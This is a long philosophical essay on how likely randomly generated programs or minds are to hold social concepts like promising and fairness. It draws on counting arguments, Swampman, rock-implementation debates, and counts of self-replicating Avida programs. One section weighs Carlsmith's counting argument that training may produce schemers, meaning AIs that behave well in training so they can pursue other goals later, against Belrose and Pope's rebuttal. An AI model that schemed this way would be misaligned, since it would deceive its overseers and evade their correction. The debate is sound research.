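Limiting program length makes it possible to calculate what proportion of programs contain a given concept, but a large space can still hold enormous numbers of programs with the concept and without it. Suppose that a random trillion-bit program has a 2<sup>-5000</sup> chance of containing whatever promising requires. The total number of programs has about 300 billion digits, and the number of programs that contain it would have only about 1,500 fewer. Yudkowsky's "chances to be true" would be plentiful, but drawing programs at random would almost certainly never produce one of them.

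Most random programs are not minds, so if only minds can have the concept of a promise, it must be more common among minds than among programs in general. A program that can learn, remember and plan already has much of what it needs to keep track of its partners. But nobody knows how much more common this makes the concept.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses people who worry about AI of switching between the claim that intelligence and motives can vary independently and the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between them. Bostrom and Armstrong both warn against inferring the second claim from the first. Bostrom says in a note that his thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be easy in practice. Armstrong expects real designers to aim at a narrow target in the space of goals, and says the thesis is mainly a warning to them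 that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

### Goals drawn at random

One version of the argument is about a superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number that represents how much an agent wants it. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, argued that such a superintelligence would do nothing we see as worthwhile. It would be unlikely to end up by chance with a preference for a diverse civilisation of sentient beings who lead interesting lives.

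*Random utility function* specifies a probability measure for drawing a utility function at random. Each utility function is a program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number, and programs with a longer description length are less likely to be drawn. The measure may need adjusting, for example to handle programs that never halt or to keep extremely simple programs from receiving almost all of the probability.

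The argument then depends on how many bits it takes to describe what humans value. If the shortest program that ranked outcomes as humans do took a hypothetical 10,000 bits, its probability would be about 2<sup>-10,000</sup>. A program that counted paperclips might be far shorter. Bostrom makes the same comparison without figures, saying it would be easier to create an AI with such simple goals than one with human-like values. A random utility function could also point to humans and rank outcomes as they would, but nobody has measured how many bits this would take.

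Yudkowsky's argument concerns motives, and an agent with a random utility function might still understand promises as well as a swindler does. Armstrong notes that almost any agent would benefit from being able to cooperate with others of similar ability, and from the negotiating, threatening and cajoling skills that cooperation involves. Such an agent would stop cooperating once cooperation no longer served its purpose. A capable agent that has to deal with others might therefore be quite likely to understand promises even if its goal were random, though it would still be unlikely to be sincerely attached to them.

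An agent might even come to value keeping its promises as an end in itself. Bostrom describes an agent that could miss out on good deals because potential partners don't trust it to fulfil its side. It might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. This requires an agent that can change its own goals and partners that can inspect them. Even if the agent's original goal were random, it would have acquired its commitment to promises because that commitment helped it make deals.

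### The principle of indifference

People who infer a probability from the number of possible minds usually rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that the principle is unsound. It works for the sides of a die because people make dice to land on each side equally often. But if a die were equally likely to come to rest in every possible three-dimensional orientation, it would nearly always end up tilted on an edge or a corner.

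The principle also gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. If one sorts minds into those that have the concept of a promise and those that don't, the chance that a random mind has it is 1/2. If one instead sorts minds by the highest of the four rungs they reach, with a fifth group for minds that reach none, the chance of reaching rung 4 is 1/5.

Bertrand's paradox involves three choices that all seem reasonable, unlike the examples above, which may look like obvious misuses. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle. The problem is to find the chance that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than a side of the triangle. Each side is 1/2 from the centre at its nearest point, so a chord is longer than a side if it passes less than 1/2 from the centre.

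- Choose two random points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first. The chance is 1/3.
- Choose a random direction from the centre and a random distance between 0 and 1 in that direction. Draw the chord that passes through this point at right angles to the direction. It is longer than a side if the distance is less than 1/2, so the chance is 1/2.
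- Choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. It is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle of radius 1/2, which has a quarter of the area. The chance is 1/4.

Each method spreads probability evenly over one quantity, which makes it uneven over others. Half of the possible distances from the centre are less than half the radius, but only a quarter of the circle's area is that close to the centre. The phrase "a random chord" leaves open which quantity to spread evenly. Once someone specifies how to draw the chord, there is a single right answer.

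Tit for tat's probability likewise depended on the coding, and was 1/32 in one and 2<sup>-65</sup> in another. The phrase "a random mind" is at least as vague as "a random chord", because one can spread probability evenly over program strings, behaviours, network weights or goals.

The paradox doesn't arise when the measure is specified. If someone writes a program by flipping fair coins, counting strings is the correct method. People rely on the principle of indifference only when they don't know how a mind will arise and use the count in place of that knowledge.

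Some philosophers try to save a restricted form of the principle of indifference. Belrose and Pope discuss Michael Huemer's proposal that when one variable explains another, we should apply the principle only to the first. If an AI contained a "goal slot" whose contents directed an all-purpose planner, its goals would explain its behaviour, and one might spread probability evenly over possible goals.

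Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view and doubt that training produces such a slot. They think that talk of goals summarises patterns of behaviour. A similar problem arises for concepts. Counting minds with and without the concept of a promise makes some sense if the concept is a separate part that a mind either has or lacks, but it is much less clear what to count if the concept is a summary of many habits.

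### An argument that networks cannot learn

Belrose and Pope mainly criticise an argument about scheming, where an AI behaves well during training in order to pursue some other goal later. The argument comes from a report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher. According to this argument, a wide range of goals would lead an AI to scheme and still do well in training, but an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well. There are therefore "more" schemers, so other things equal, training should select one.

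They reply with a parody of the argument. A network overfits when it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Only fairly specific functions get the new examples right, whereas a function that overfits can do almost anything on them. There are therefore "more" functions that overfit, so training should select one of those.

Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999<sup>100,000,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>430,100,828</sup>, functions that assign a sum to every pair. The network saw only 992 problems in training. About 10<sup>430,096,561</sup> of these functions answer all of those correctly. The share of them that also get more than half of the other problems right is so small that high-precision software rounded it to zero. Yet the trained network generalised to new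 problems.

The parody shows that training does not select with equal probability from all the functions that fit the examples. A function selected that way would almost certainly overfit, so the counting argument is correct about random selection. The parody does not show which functions training favours, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Counting programs and weights instead

Defenders of counting arguments reply that they never meant to count functions. In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. An AI's goal could be "aardvark", "abacus" or any other word, and there are far more such goals than ways of saying "helpfulness". In terms of simplicity, "the goal is", followed by whatever is in the computer's memory, is a shorter specification than "the goal is helpfulness". Shorter specifications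 leave more bits free, so more bit strings satisfy them. Tit for tat gained probability in the same way, because 48 of its 64 table entries could hold almost anything.

If simple functions correspond to more weight settings, counting weight settings favours addition over a patternless list of sums that matches addition on 992 problems. We should then expect the network to generalise, so the parody no longer works against this way of counting.

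People disagree about whether earlier counting arguments were meant this way. Defenders point out that these arguments usually mention complexity and bits. Critics doubt that anyone understands the space of weights well enough to make such an argument. For example, swapping two units and their connections changes the list of weights but not the behaviour, so anyone making the argument would have to count these duplicates.

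Another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay asks what counting contributes once some possibilities get more weight than others. A lottery ticket will probably lose because almost all tickets lose, but this inference works only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but one can still be confident that the true bias is close to 0.6. A defender of the counting argument answers that one always needs a measure, or way of weighting the possibilities, and that an AI's goals would differ from human values under every measure that seems reasonable.

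Giving more weight to simple programs raises the probability of rules as short as tit for tat. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, thought that different searches would find the same simple ideas. The weighting adds much less to the probability of a concept that no short program produces.

### When counting is all there is to go on

Carlsmith prefers a weaker version, which he calls the "hazy counting argument". He argues that because there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still do well in training, the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some further reason to think training would avoid it. He admits the argument is "not especially principled". Belrose and Pope object that it applies the principle of indifference to an ill-defined set of "ways".

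Everyday cases show why the hazy version is hard to dismiss. Suppose we know only that Bob went to a restaurant on Saturday in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It would be strange to be confident that he did not eat Chinese food. We then learn that he played golf the week before, when he could choose from a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. Counting would have wrongly predicted a cinema, but we learn little from that about where he ate. Similarly, we can't tell what else training favours just from the fact that networks don't overfit. And if one of a thousand townspeople is a murderer and there are no clues, most of us would spread our suspicion widely. Anyone who rejects all such reasoning needs to offer another way to judge these cases.

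For social concepts, the hazy argument would be that a mind can lack a concept of fairness in many ways, so until someone explains why minds would tend to have one, we should take seriously the possibility that a given mind doesn't. This is reasonable, but it can't justify a probability as extreme as one in 10<sup>1,000</sup>, and any good evidence about how the mind arose should outweigh it.

Rejecting the uniform measure is not a reason to adopt a more favourable one. Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. But if the number of possible schemers is not evidence of how probable they are, it can't show that they are unlikely either. Such a low estimate also requires evidence about what training favours. Belrose and Pope mention some, such as a tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change. Likewise,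 refuting a counting argument against fairness in random minds gives no reason to expect fairness in them.

### Creationist arithmetic

SE Gyges's *counting arguments and ai* compares counting arguments about AI with those that creationists use against evolution. Creationists calculate that the odds of some biological structure arising at random are one in 10<sup>77</sup> or one in 10<sup>150</sup>, and conclude that evolution could not have produced it. The calculation leaves out the information that selection accumulates over generations and the similarity between working parts. For example, the proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so the green one is fairly easy to make from the red one, even though it would be very unlikely to arise from scratch.

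Gyges argues that the same applies to AI. People develop new systems from existing ones and train them on data that mostly comes from humans, so they search near what they already have. Almost all other possible minds have a negligible chance of existing, so it doesn't matter how many there are.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats training as a blind draw, but it is not always clear that the writers Gyges criticises do so. Gyges takes Yudkowsky's sentence about a randomly generated utility function as conclusive evidence that Yudkowsky worries about drawing minds at random. However, the sentence only describes what an agent with such a function would do, without claiming that anyone will build one. Gyges has a stronger case against a passage in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly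 unlikely" to be aligned with ours, "no matter how it was trained". The size of the space can't establish this, because the claim covers minds that people have trained.

The comparison with creationism also doesn't apply to a program that really does come from coin flips. Creationists go wrong by applying the odds of a blind draw to a process that isn't one. Gyges agrees that a blind draw is hopeless and compares it to a Boltzmann brain, a complete brain that forms by chance. Gyges says a large untrained network is equivalent and has "astronomically poor" odds of doing anything useful or interesting, but gives no measurements.

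A search that rewards partial successes may still not lead to social concepts. Most possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse might specify one without legs, but legs are common because they help animals move on land. For a process to produce a concept of fairness reliably, fairness or something that leads to it would have to be similarly useful. In Gyges's argument, such concepts are useful mainly because the system learns from human data. Gyges accepts that a system with no human values in its training data or objective would learn few if any human-like traits.

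### How much information a favourable measure needs

Some defenders of counting arguments claim that human-like goals would be rare under almost any measure, unless someone built very specific information into the measure. To make "almost any measure" precise, they would need a measure over the measures themselves. However, one can prove a similar claim using algorithmic probability.

Changing the measure over minds, like changing the language, can raise a concept's probability only by a limited factor. If the instructions for drawing minds according to some measure are k bits long, coin flips will produce those instructions with probability 2<sup>-k</sup>. A concept is therefore at most 2<sup>k</sup> times as likely under that measure as under algorithmic probability.

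If a concept is very unlikely under algorithmic probability, any measure that makes it likely has to contain a lot of information. This information could be in the environment where the minds evolve or in a collection of human writing, and does not have to look like a definition of the concept.

The result doesn't establish how low the algorithmic probability is. If a short program can simulate a world whose inhabitants make promises and then pick out one of those inhabitants, that program defines a measure under which promising is likely, even though nobody needed to write anything about promises into it.

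## Whether a structure made by chance would count as a social concept

The calculations so far assume that an observer could tell whether a program has the concept of a promise by examining it. Some philosophers hold that nothing inside a program could settle this, because having a concept also requires a suitable past or a community. If they are right, a program just generated by coin flips has no concept of a promise, whatever it does, and the probability is zero under every measure. Other philosophers have argued that almost any physical object, even a rock, can be interpreted as running any program. If so, the probability is close to one. The probability therefore depends on what counts as having the concept, which has to be decided before calculating it.

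### The man from the swamp

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined a case in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends in English and seems to write philosophy articles. No one can tell the difference. But in a passage quoted in *On Swampkinds* (Millikan, 2014), Davidson denies that the replica can recognise anyone, since it has never met anyone before. He doesn't see how it could mean anything by its words or have any thoughts.

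Davidson compared thoughts to sunburn. Two patches of skin may be in exactly the same condition, but a patch is sunburned only if the sun caused that condition. Similarly, two people could be physically alike but think different things because their pasts differ.

Millikan reports a practical objection to Swampman from biologists. Large molecules such as haemoglobin form only through a long series of reactions in the right order, because the pieces won't stick if someone just throws them together. Random programs don't have this problem, since coin flips can produce any string of bits and a computer will run whatever it gets. If an engineer spent a year writing a program that makes and keeps promises, and someone else got the same bits by flipping coins, the second program would be a swamp program that behaved identically to the first.

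### Why history might matter

One argument for requiring a history starts from the earlier requirement that a representation must be able to misrepresent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that use biological function to explain error. On the usual version, a body part's function is whatever earlier parts of that type did that led natural selection to preserve them. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Similarly, a brain state may have the function of responding to one thing and misrepresent when it responds to another. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this account of error as an advantage over other naturalistic theories of meaning.

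Swampman's organs have no such past, so Millikan thinks that nothing in his head works properly or improperly. On her view, if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much its function as thinking is. The swamp program raises the same difficulty. Suppose it marks a neighbour as a promise-breaker after the neighbour delivers a token on time. This could be a mistake about promises or a correct record of something else, such as deliveries on odd-numbered steps. The engineer's purposes could settle which it is for her program, but nobody made the swamp program for a purpose.

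Millikan's second argument is that Swampman's dispositions to respond to things can't alone settle what his thoughts are about. His actual encounters don't settle whether his thoughts are about Davidson's wife, since he may mistake her sister for her and never find out. Encounters that could have happened but didn't must therefore count too. But if all of these count, his thoughts about rabbits are equally about the mechanical rabbits at Disneyland, which would fool him. Counting only encounters under "normal conditions" helps only if something determines what is normal for him, and Millikan argues that only a past could do that. She admits that she is leaving it to her opponents to find another rule, so she hasn't proved that there isn't one.

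These theories disagree about which past is needed. Millikan requires both an evolutionary history and a personal one. Fred Dretske appealed to functions that come from conditioning, in which an animal learns from the consequences of its behaviour. Others count the selection of ideas within a culture or of connections within a brain. Davidson said that an accidental creature like Swampman could think, but only after it had time to build up a causal history. A theory based on learning could agree, but on Millikan's theory, waiting wouldn't give Swampman the evolutionary history he lacks.

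History can also involve more than one party. *Teleosemantics* (2016) discusses monkeys that respond to each other's calls, and distinguishes a call's producer from its consumers. On this analysis, the consumers' behaviour determines what the call means. If the same is true of signal Z, its meaning depends partly on how neighbours have responded to it and how well those responses have served them, which nobody could learn by examining the sender.

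History-based theories favor the evolved worlds of the earlier calculation for a reason unrelated to description length. Creatures that evolve in a world simulated by a short random program have ancestors and a past with one another. If another random program directly writes out a society identical to theirs at one moment, its members lack that history, as Swampman does.

### Does the duplicate think anyway?

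Many people find it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts when his family would find his remarks witty and interesting. A more specific objection starts from consciousness. Many philosophers think that a person's experience at a given moment depends only on the physical state of their body at that moment. If so, Swampman sees red when Davidson would have. It then seems to him that something is red, which looks like a thought about the world. Dretske avoided this conclusion by holding that experience also depends on history, so Swampman has no experiences.

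Dretske tried to weaken the intuition that Swampman has thoughts by imagining a storm in a junkyard that happens to assemble a replica of his old Tercel, except that the needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Nobody designed the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't broken, though we may be tempted to say it is. This seems right about the gauge, but someone who accepts it might still insist that Swampman has thoughts.

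Another objection is that science should classify things by what they can cause. Davidson's beliefs and their counterparts in Swampman have the same effects, so they should belong to the same kind. The encyclopedia's reply is that biology often classifies by history. If an organ had to filter blood to count as a kidney, the failed kidneys of people on dialysis would not be kidneys.

Millikan considers whether the dispute is only about words. She replies that people can learn about humans in general from a few of them because humans inherit copies of genes from a common stock and selection keeps them similar. Swampman has no such connection to humans. One can predict that he will salivate at food, but only because he matches Davidson, who is human.

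If a person handles ten promises as we would, we can expect them to handle the eleventh that way too, because we know what people are like. If every entry in a program's table of responses comes from separate coin flips, ten correct entries are no evidence about the eleventh. Under algorithmic probability they are evidence, because one short rule is much more likely than a long list of answers that happen to be correct.

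A program's history doesn't help predict what it will do once its full structure is known. The engineer's program and the swamp program will hand over the same tokens. History matters for claims that the program was mistaken or that its signals were about promises. It therefore makes sense to give two probabilities, one for the structure alone and one for the structure with a suitable past.

### Concepts that depend on other people

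Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that even a thinker's whole personal history may not determine what they think. In Michael McKinsey's version of the argument, Oscar knows that he has arthritis in his ankles and comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, and Oscar accepts the correction. If Oscar had lived exactly the same life in a community that also used "arthritis" for ailments of muscles and bones, his belief would have been true, so it would have been a different belief. Burge, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, says Oscar would then have lacked some and probably all of the beliefs that we describe using the word "arthritis".

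The argument carries over to social concepts. If someone thinks that a contract must be in writing, Burge would say that they have a false belief about contracts rather than a true one about some narrower kind of agreement. This could make it easier for a random program to have a social concept. If it interacted with people, used their word and accepted their corrections, it could have the concept of a contract with only a rough idea of what contracts are. A program on its own couldn't get the concept this way, because it would have nobody to defer to.

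Davidson rejected this part of Burge's view, although he agreed that the outside world affects what people think. He had once believed that only calcium deposits could cause arthritis. He said that a report of his thoughts would need to mention this belief if a doctor had to rely on it. He concluded that he and a better-informed friend would not have had quite the same thought.

Money and promises may themselves depend on other people to exist. John Searle holds that a piece of paper is money because people collectively accept it as money. Nothing in its physical make-up lets it settle debts. Similarly, saying certain words counts as taking on an obligation because people accept that it does. A banknote that fell behind the printing press and never circulated would still be money because people accept notes of that kind, but no note would be money if nobody had ever accepted any.

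A lone random mind therefore could not have money, but it might still have the concept of money. People have a concept of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist, and Burge allowed that someone could have beliefs about water even if there were no water. Searle thinks thoughts are in the head, and that even an isolated brain in a vat could have attitudes of the form "we accept", though it would be wrong in thinking that anyone else existed. On his view, a lone mind might mistakenly believe it was rich.

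On history-based theories, it is harder for the lone mind to have the concept of money, because money has never played a part in its past. The encyclopedia describes a possible solution for the concept of a unicorn, which is to build it from the concepts of horses and horns. One might similarly build the concept of money from those of agents, exchange and acceptance. A mind that had just come from coin flips would lack these concepts, unlike a castaway who grew up among people. This conclusion is provisional because, according to the encyclopedia, no naturalistic theory yet makes clear how people think about democracy or virtue.

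Someone can also use money without having the concept of it. A toddler who gives a shopkeeper a coin has handed over real money, because other people accept it as money. A random program in a human market could transfer real money in the same way.

The chance that random programs would *have* money among themselves may be much lower than the chance that one of them would have the concept. Suppose that one random program in a million has the attitudes that collective acceptance requires. If the ten members of a group are drawn separately, the chance that all ten have these attitudes is 10<sup>-60</sup>, and they might still disagree about which tokens count as money. If the ten are copies of a single drawn program, the chance is one in a million, and they will probably agree.

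### When concepts come too cheaply

The standard could also be so weak that everything meets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) recounts Ian Hinckfuss's suggestion that a pail of water might briefly run a human program "simply by chance", because so much is going on among its molecules. Searle claimed that under the right interpretation the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

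In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out and criticises a proof that Hilary Putnam offered in 1988. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam's example alternates between states A and B. To show that a rock runs it from 12:00 to 12:07, Putnam relies on the fact that outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. He divides the seven minutes into seven stages and defines A as "stage 1, 3, 5 or 7" and B as "stage 2, 4 or 6". The rock then goes through ABABABA, as the automaton would. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input. If having a mind is a matter of running the right program, then, as Oron Shagrir points out, these claims give the rock the same functional organisation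 as a human.

To read a long history of promises into a rock, someone would have to know the history already and match each stage of the rock to a stage of the history. The information is in that list of matches, much as it was in the definition of the invented computer on which 101 meant "make and keep promises". Jack Copeland similarly objects to interpretations that people construct after the fact, because a real computer generates the successive steps for its user.

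Chalmers's main reply is that whether a system runs a program also depends on transitions that did not occur. If an automaton's rule is that state C leads to state D, a system that runs it would have gone into D if it had been in C, even if it never was. The transitions that did occur must be reliable too. The encyclopedia's example is a rock that warms in the morning sun, so that an observer can label its rising temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1. In the evening, a rock at the first temperature might cool instead of warming to the second. The rock matched one run of the automaton, which Chalmers calls a trace, but it doesn't have the automaton's structure.

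Chalmers then shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which goes reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of states, and these can be labeled to match all the automaton's transitions, including those that did not occur. Chalmers concludes that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. A videotape of his life could go through a fixed sequence of states, but it couldn't respond if something different happened.

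The requirement is stricter for a system that takes input, because the system would have to respond correctly even to inputs it never received. But an object that behaves correctly and keeps a full record of its inputs can still meet it too easily. Chalmers compares a machine that prints zero whatever number it receives with one that checks whether the number is prime and then prints zero either way. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it counts as running the second machine's program, although it never checks whether the number is prime.

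Chalmers's solution is to describe a state as a combination of parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Some systems would still wrongly count as running the program, but they would have to grow impossibly fast. One with only three parts would become about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger within 100 steps. Chalmers leaves open how to exclude these systems.

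Some philosophers doubt that events that never happen can matter to a mind. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) replies to Chalmers with the weaker claim that every open physical system implements an automaton's trace for a limited time. Tim Maudlin asked whether blocking a connection that a system wasn't using could change its conscious experience. This difficulty is serious for theories of experience but less serious for concepts, because having a concept includes being able to apply it to new cases. Someone who could judge only the one division of tokens they saw would not have a concept of fairness.

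### A program that prints one fair division

Suppose that a random program prints "5 5", and an observer reads this as an equal division of ten tokens between two neighbours. If the program had picked the first neighbour's share at random from the whole numbers 0 to 10, the chance of an equal division would have been 1 in 11. The observer has seen the output of only one run and, according to Chalmers's reply, should ask what the program would have printed with twelve tokens or three neighbours.

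A program that ignores its input and always prints "5 5" fails whenever the number of tokens isn't 10. If a program instead chooses a division at random, separately for each even number of tokens from 2 to 20, the chance that all ten divisions are equal is about one in 14 billion. Under algorithmic probability, a program that halves its input would be a far more likely explanation for ten equal divisions.

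A program that only halves numbers does not have a concept of fairness. It would print the same thing as a program that weighed claims as long as the claims were equal, so the observer could test it with unequal ones, for example by telling it that one neighbour had done all the work or had given up any claim to the tokens. If the program cannot receive such information, the observer can pause it, look for a record of each neighbour's contribution and change one record at a time. If no part of the program serves as such a record, or if changing it makes no difference, the program does not weigh claims. A program that always divided equally might follow a rule of equality, but the observer would need evidence that it treated other divisions as wrong.

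### What each view would test

A program that did well on all of this would still face different tests from different philosophers.

| View | What the observer should check | Could a program fresh from coin flips pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers: the right structure of causes | Whether the division changes correctly when claims, neighbours or stored records change | Yes |
| Davidson: a personal history | Whether its states came to respond to neighbours through dealings with them | Not at first, but it could later |
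| Millikan: an evolutionary history as well | Whether selection preserved such states in its ancestors because of what they did | No, though its descendants might |
| Burge: a linguistic community | Whether it shares a word with others and accepts correction about it | Only after joining a community, if it relies on others for the meaning |
| Searle: collective acceptance | Whether the group accepts the tokens as money or the signals as promises | Not alone, but this tests whether money or promises exist, not whether the program has the concept |

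An observer can carry out Chalmers's test with a copy of the program and a computer. For the historical tests, they would also need to know the program's origin and later history. The program's descendants could pass Millikan's test if it made varied copies of itself and some survived because they kept track of their neighbours. The original program would still have arisen by chance, but its descendants would have the kind of history of selection that Swampman lacks.

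## Searches through small random programs

A random program can start a history of selection only if it copies itself. Researchers can test for copying automatically, so they have checked billions of random programs and counted how many copy themselves. Others have listed the smallest possible programs and examined everything they did. None of these researchers looked for social concepts, but their searches provide measured frequencies where the earlier calculations relied on guesses.

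### The first few thousand Turing machines

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) argued that people could probably talk with intelligent aliens because both would have come across some of the same ideas. Part of his evidence came from an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow listed Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape by following a finite table of rules, and examined the first few thousand. Some stopped, many just erased their input, and most quickly began repeating the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all repeatedly made a string of symbols one symbol longer.

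Minsky regarded this as a simple form of counting and called these machines "A-machines". He expected machines that count in a similar but not identical way, or "B-machines", to appear much later in the list because they would need far more complicated rules. If so, a mind that searched through simple processes would find many A-machines before its first B-machine.

Minsky generalised this into the sparseness principle, the idea that if two fairly simple processes produce similar things, those things will probably be identical. A short table of rules can have endless consequences, but there are few short tables, so usually no other short table produces a slightly changed version of those consequences. His example is an attempt to remove the number 4 from arithmetic. Two plus two must then equal something else, say 5. But 5 now has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once arithmetic is consistent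 again, only the names of the numbers have changed.

Minsky's experiment is thin evidence for such a broad principle. He reports no counts and calls his own arguments "very weak". A much larger search has since been done for a different purpose. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) examines how long a Turing machine with five states and two symbols can run on a blank tape before it halts. Such a machine has ten rules with 21 options each, so there are about 16.7 trillion machines. Many differ only in rules they never use or in the names of their states, so the researchers needed to examine only 181,385,789. They proved that every machine that halts does so within 47,176,870 steps.

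Automatic methods settled all but 13 of the machines, and those 13 needed individual proofs. One of them keeps a pair of counters in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence. Another contains a disguised Gray code, a way of writing numbers in which each differs from the next in a single digit. These look like B-machines, and they need only ten rules. Minsky could reply that they count the same numbers and only write them differently. Blanchard and colleagues sorted machines by whether they halt, so their proof doesn't show how many of the machines count numbers.

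The search also shows how hard it can be to find out what a small program does. Researchers began working seriously on the five-state machines in 1983, and the proof appeared in 2024. Whether a program ever halts is a much more precise question than whether it has the concept of a promise.

### From counting to trade

Minsky thought sparseness applied well beyond arithmetic. He expected every evolving intelligence to come across certain ideas about causes, goals and economics, because nothing equally simple would do the same job. He suggested that humans and aliens could use concepts such as utility and simple program-like processes to discuss trade. He also had an intuition that sparseness would support Lincos, a language the mathematician Hans Freudenthal designed for talking to aliens. Lincos starts with mathematics and works up to social matters.

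But he discusses only arithmetic in detail, and admits that "At some point sparseness has to fail", because complicated things can vary in all kinds of ways. He also warns that people are bad at judging which of their concepts are simple. Standing on two feet feels easy, but it relies on very complex machinery in the brain.

Much of what Minsky calls economics is managing limited space, time and materials, which even a solitary mind would need to do. Trade also involves a second agent with its own aims. Minsky's experiment can't show whether ideas about other agents are equally sparse, because each Turing machine ran alone on its own tape.

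Tit for tat illustrates where sparseness might fail. In the five-bit table described earlier, changing any one bit produces another strategy that is just as short. Two copies of tit for tat always cooperate with each other. Changing the opening move makes two copies defect against each other forever. Changing the response to mutual defection leaves two copies always cooperating, but makes the strategy more forgiving towards other opponents. Arithmetic doesn't allow small changes like these, but fairness probably does. Ten tokens could be divided equally, by need or by contribution. These rules are all simple, and a different mind might settle on any of them.

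### Self-replicators in Avida

Avida is a system in which small computer programs compete for memory and processing time. Its programs use 26 instructions, labelled a to z. A self-replicator has to reserve memory for its offspring, copy its instructions into that memory and split the copy off. LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015), in *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, explain that Avida's designers wrote the first self-replicator by hand because they assumed such programs were too rare to find by chance.

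One standard hand-written replicator has 15 instructions, each from a set of 26, so the chance of drawing exactly that sequence is 26<sup>-15</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>-22</sup>. A thousand processors that each tested a million programs a second would need about 50,000 years to find it. Adami and LaBar tested a billion random programs of that length and found 58 self-replicators, all different. This is about 10<sup>14</sup> times as many as expected if only one sequence could replicate. By the formula P = D<sup>-I</sup>, where P is the fraction of programs that replicate and D is the number of possible instructions, the functional information I is about 5.1 instructions, so roughly ten of the 15 can vary freely.

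A program counted as a self-replicator only if it split off a copy within a fixed number of steps and its offspring could reproduce too. Many programs failed the second test because they divided into two programs that could not reproduce.

For short programs, a complete search is possible. *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) tested all 209 billion programs of length 8 and found 914 self-replicators. *Information-theoretic characterization of the complete genotype-phenotype map of a complex pre-biotic world* (C G and Adami, 2021) tested all 5.43 trillion programs of length 9.

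| Length | Programs tested | Self-replicators | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6 and 7 | All | 0 | None |
| 8 | All 209 billion | 914 | 1 in 228 million |
| 9 | All 5.43 trillion | 36,171 | 1 in 150 million |
| 15 | 1 billion at random | 58 | 1 in 17 million |
| 30 | 1 billion at random | 106 | 1 in 9 million |
| 100 | 300 million at random | 17 | 1 in 18 million |

The table fits the two effects of length described earlier, since the frequency rises at first and seems to fall again by length 100.

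These frequencies depend heavily on the language. All 914 replicators of length 8 contain the same three instructions, one that reserves memory, one that copies a single instruction and one that splits off the offspring. Avida's designers built these steps into the language, so random programs only had to combine them. Adami and LaBar point out that replicators would be very easy to find if one letter meant "replicate the entire sequence". LaBar and colleagues add that the instructions have changed since 1993 and that random searches using the current set find replicators.

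The complete searches also show that replicators cluster together. Changing one instruction of a length-9 program can produce 225 different programs. The most robust replicator has 74 other replicators among these neighbours, and the most fragile has none. If replicators were scattered evenly, a replicator would almost never have another as a neighbour. At length 8, C G and colleagues found 41 separate clusters, and the four largest contain almost 75% of the replicators. A search that starts from one replicator and makes small changes would therefore find others far more quickly than a blind search. However, the replicators at length 8 use two different copying methods, and no chain of single changes leads from one method to the other without passing through programs that can't replicate.

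### Biased typewriters

Random typing is more likely to produce the word "origins" if each letter is typed as often as it occurs in English. Adami and LaBar call this method a biased typewriter and tried it on Avida. They measured how often each instruction occurred in the 58 replicators of length 15, then drew another billion programs with those frequencies and found 14,495 replicators, about 250 times as many.

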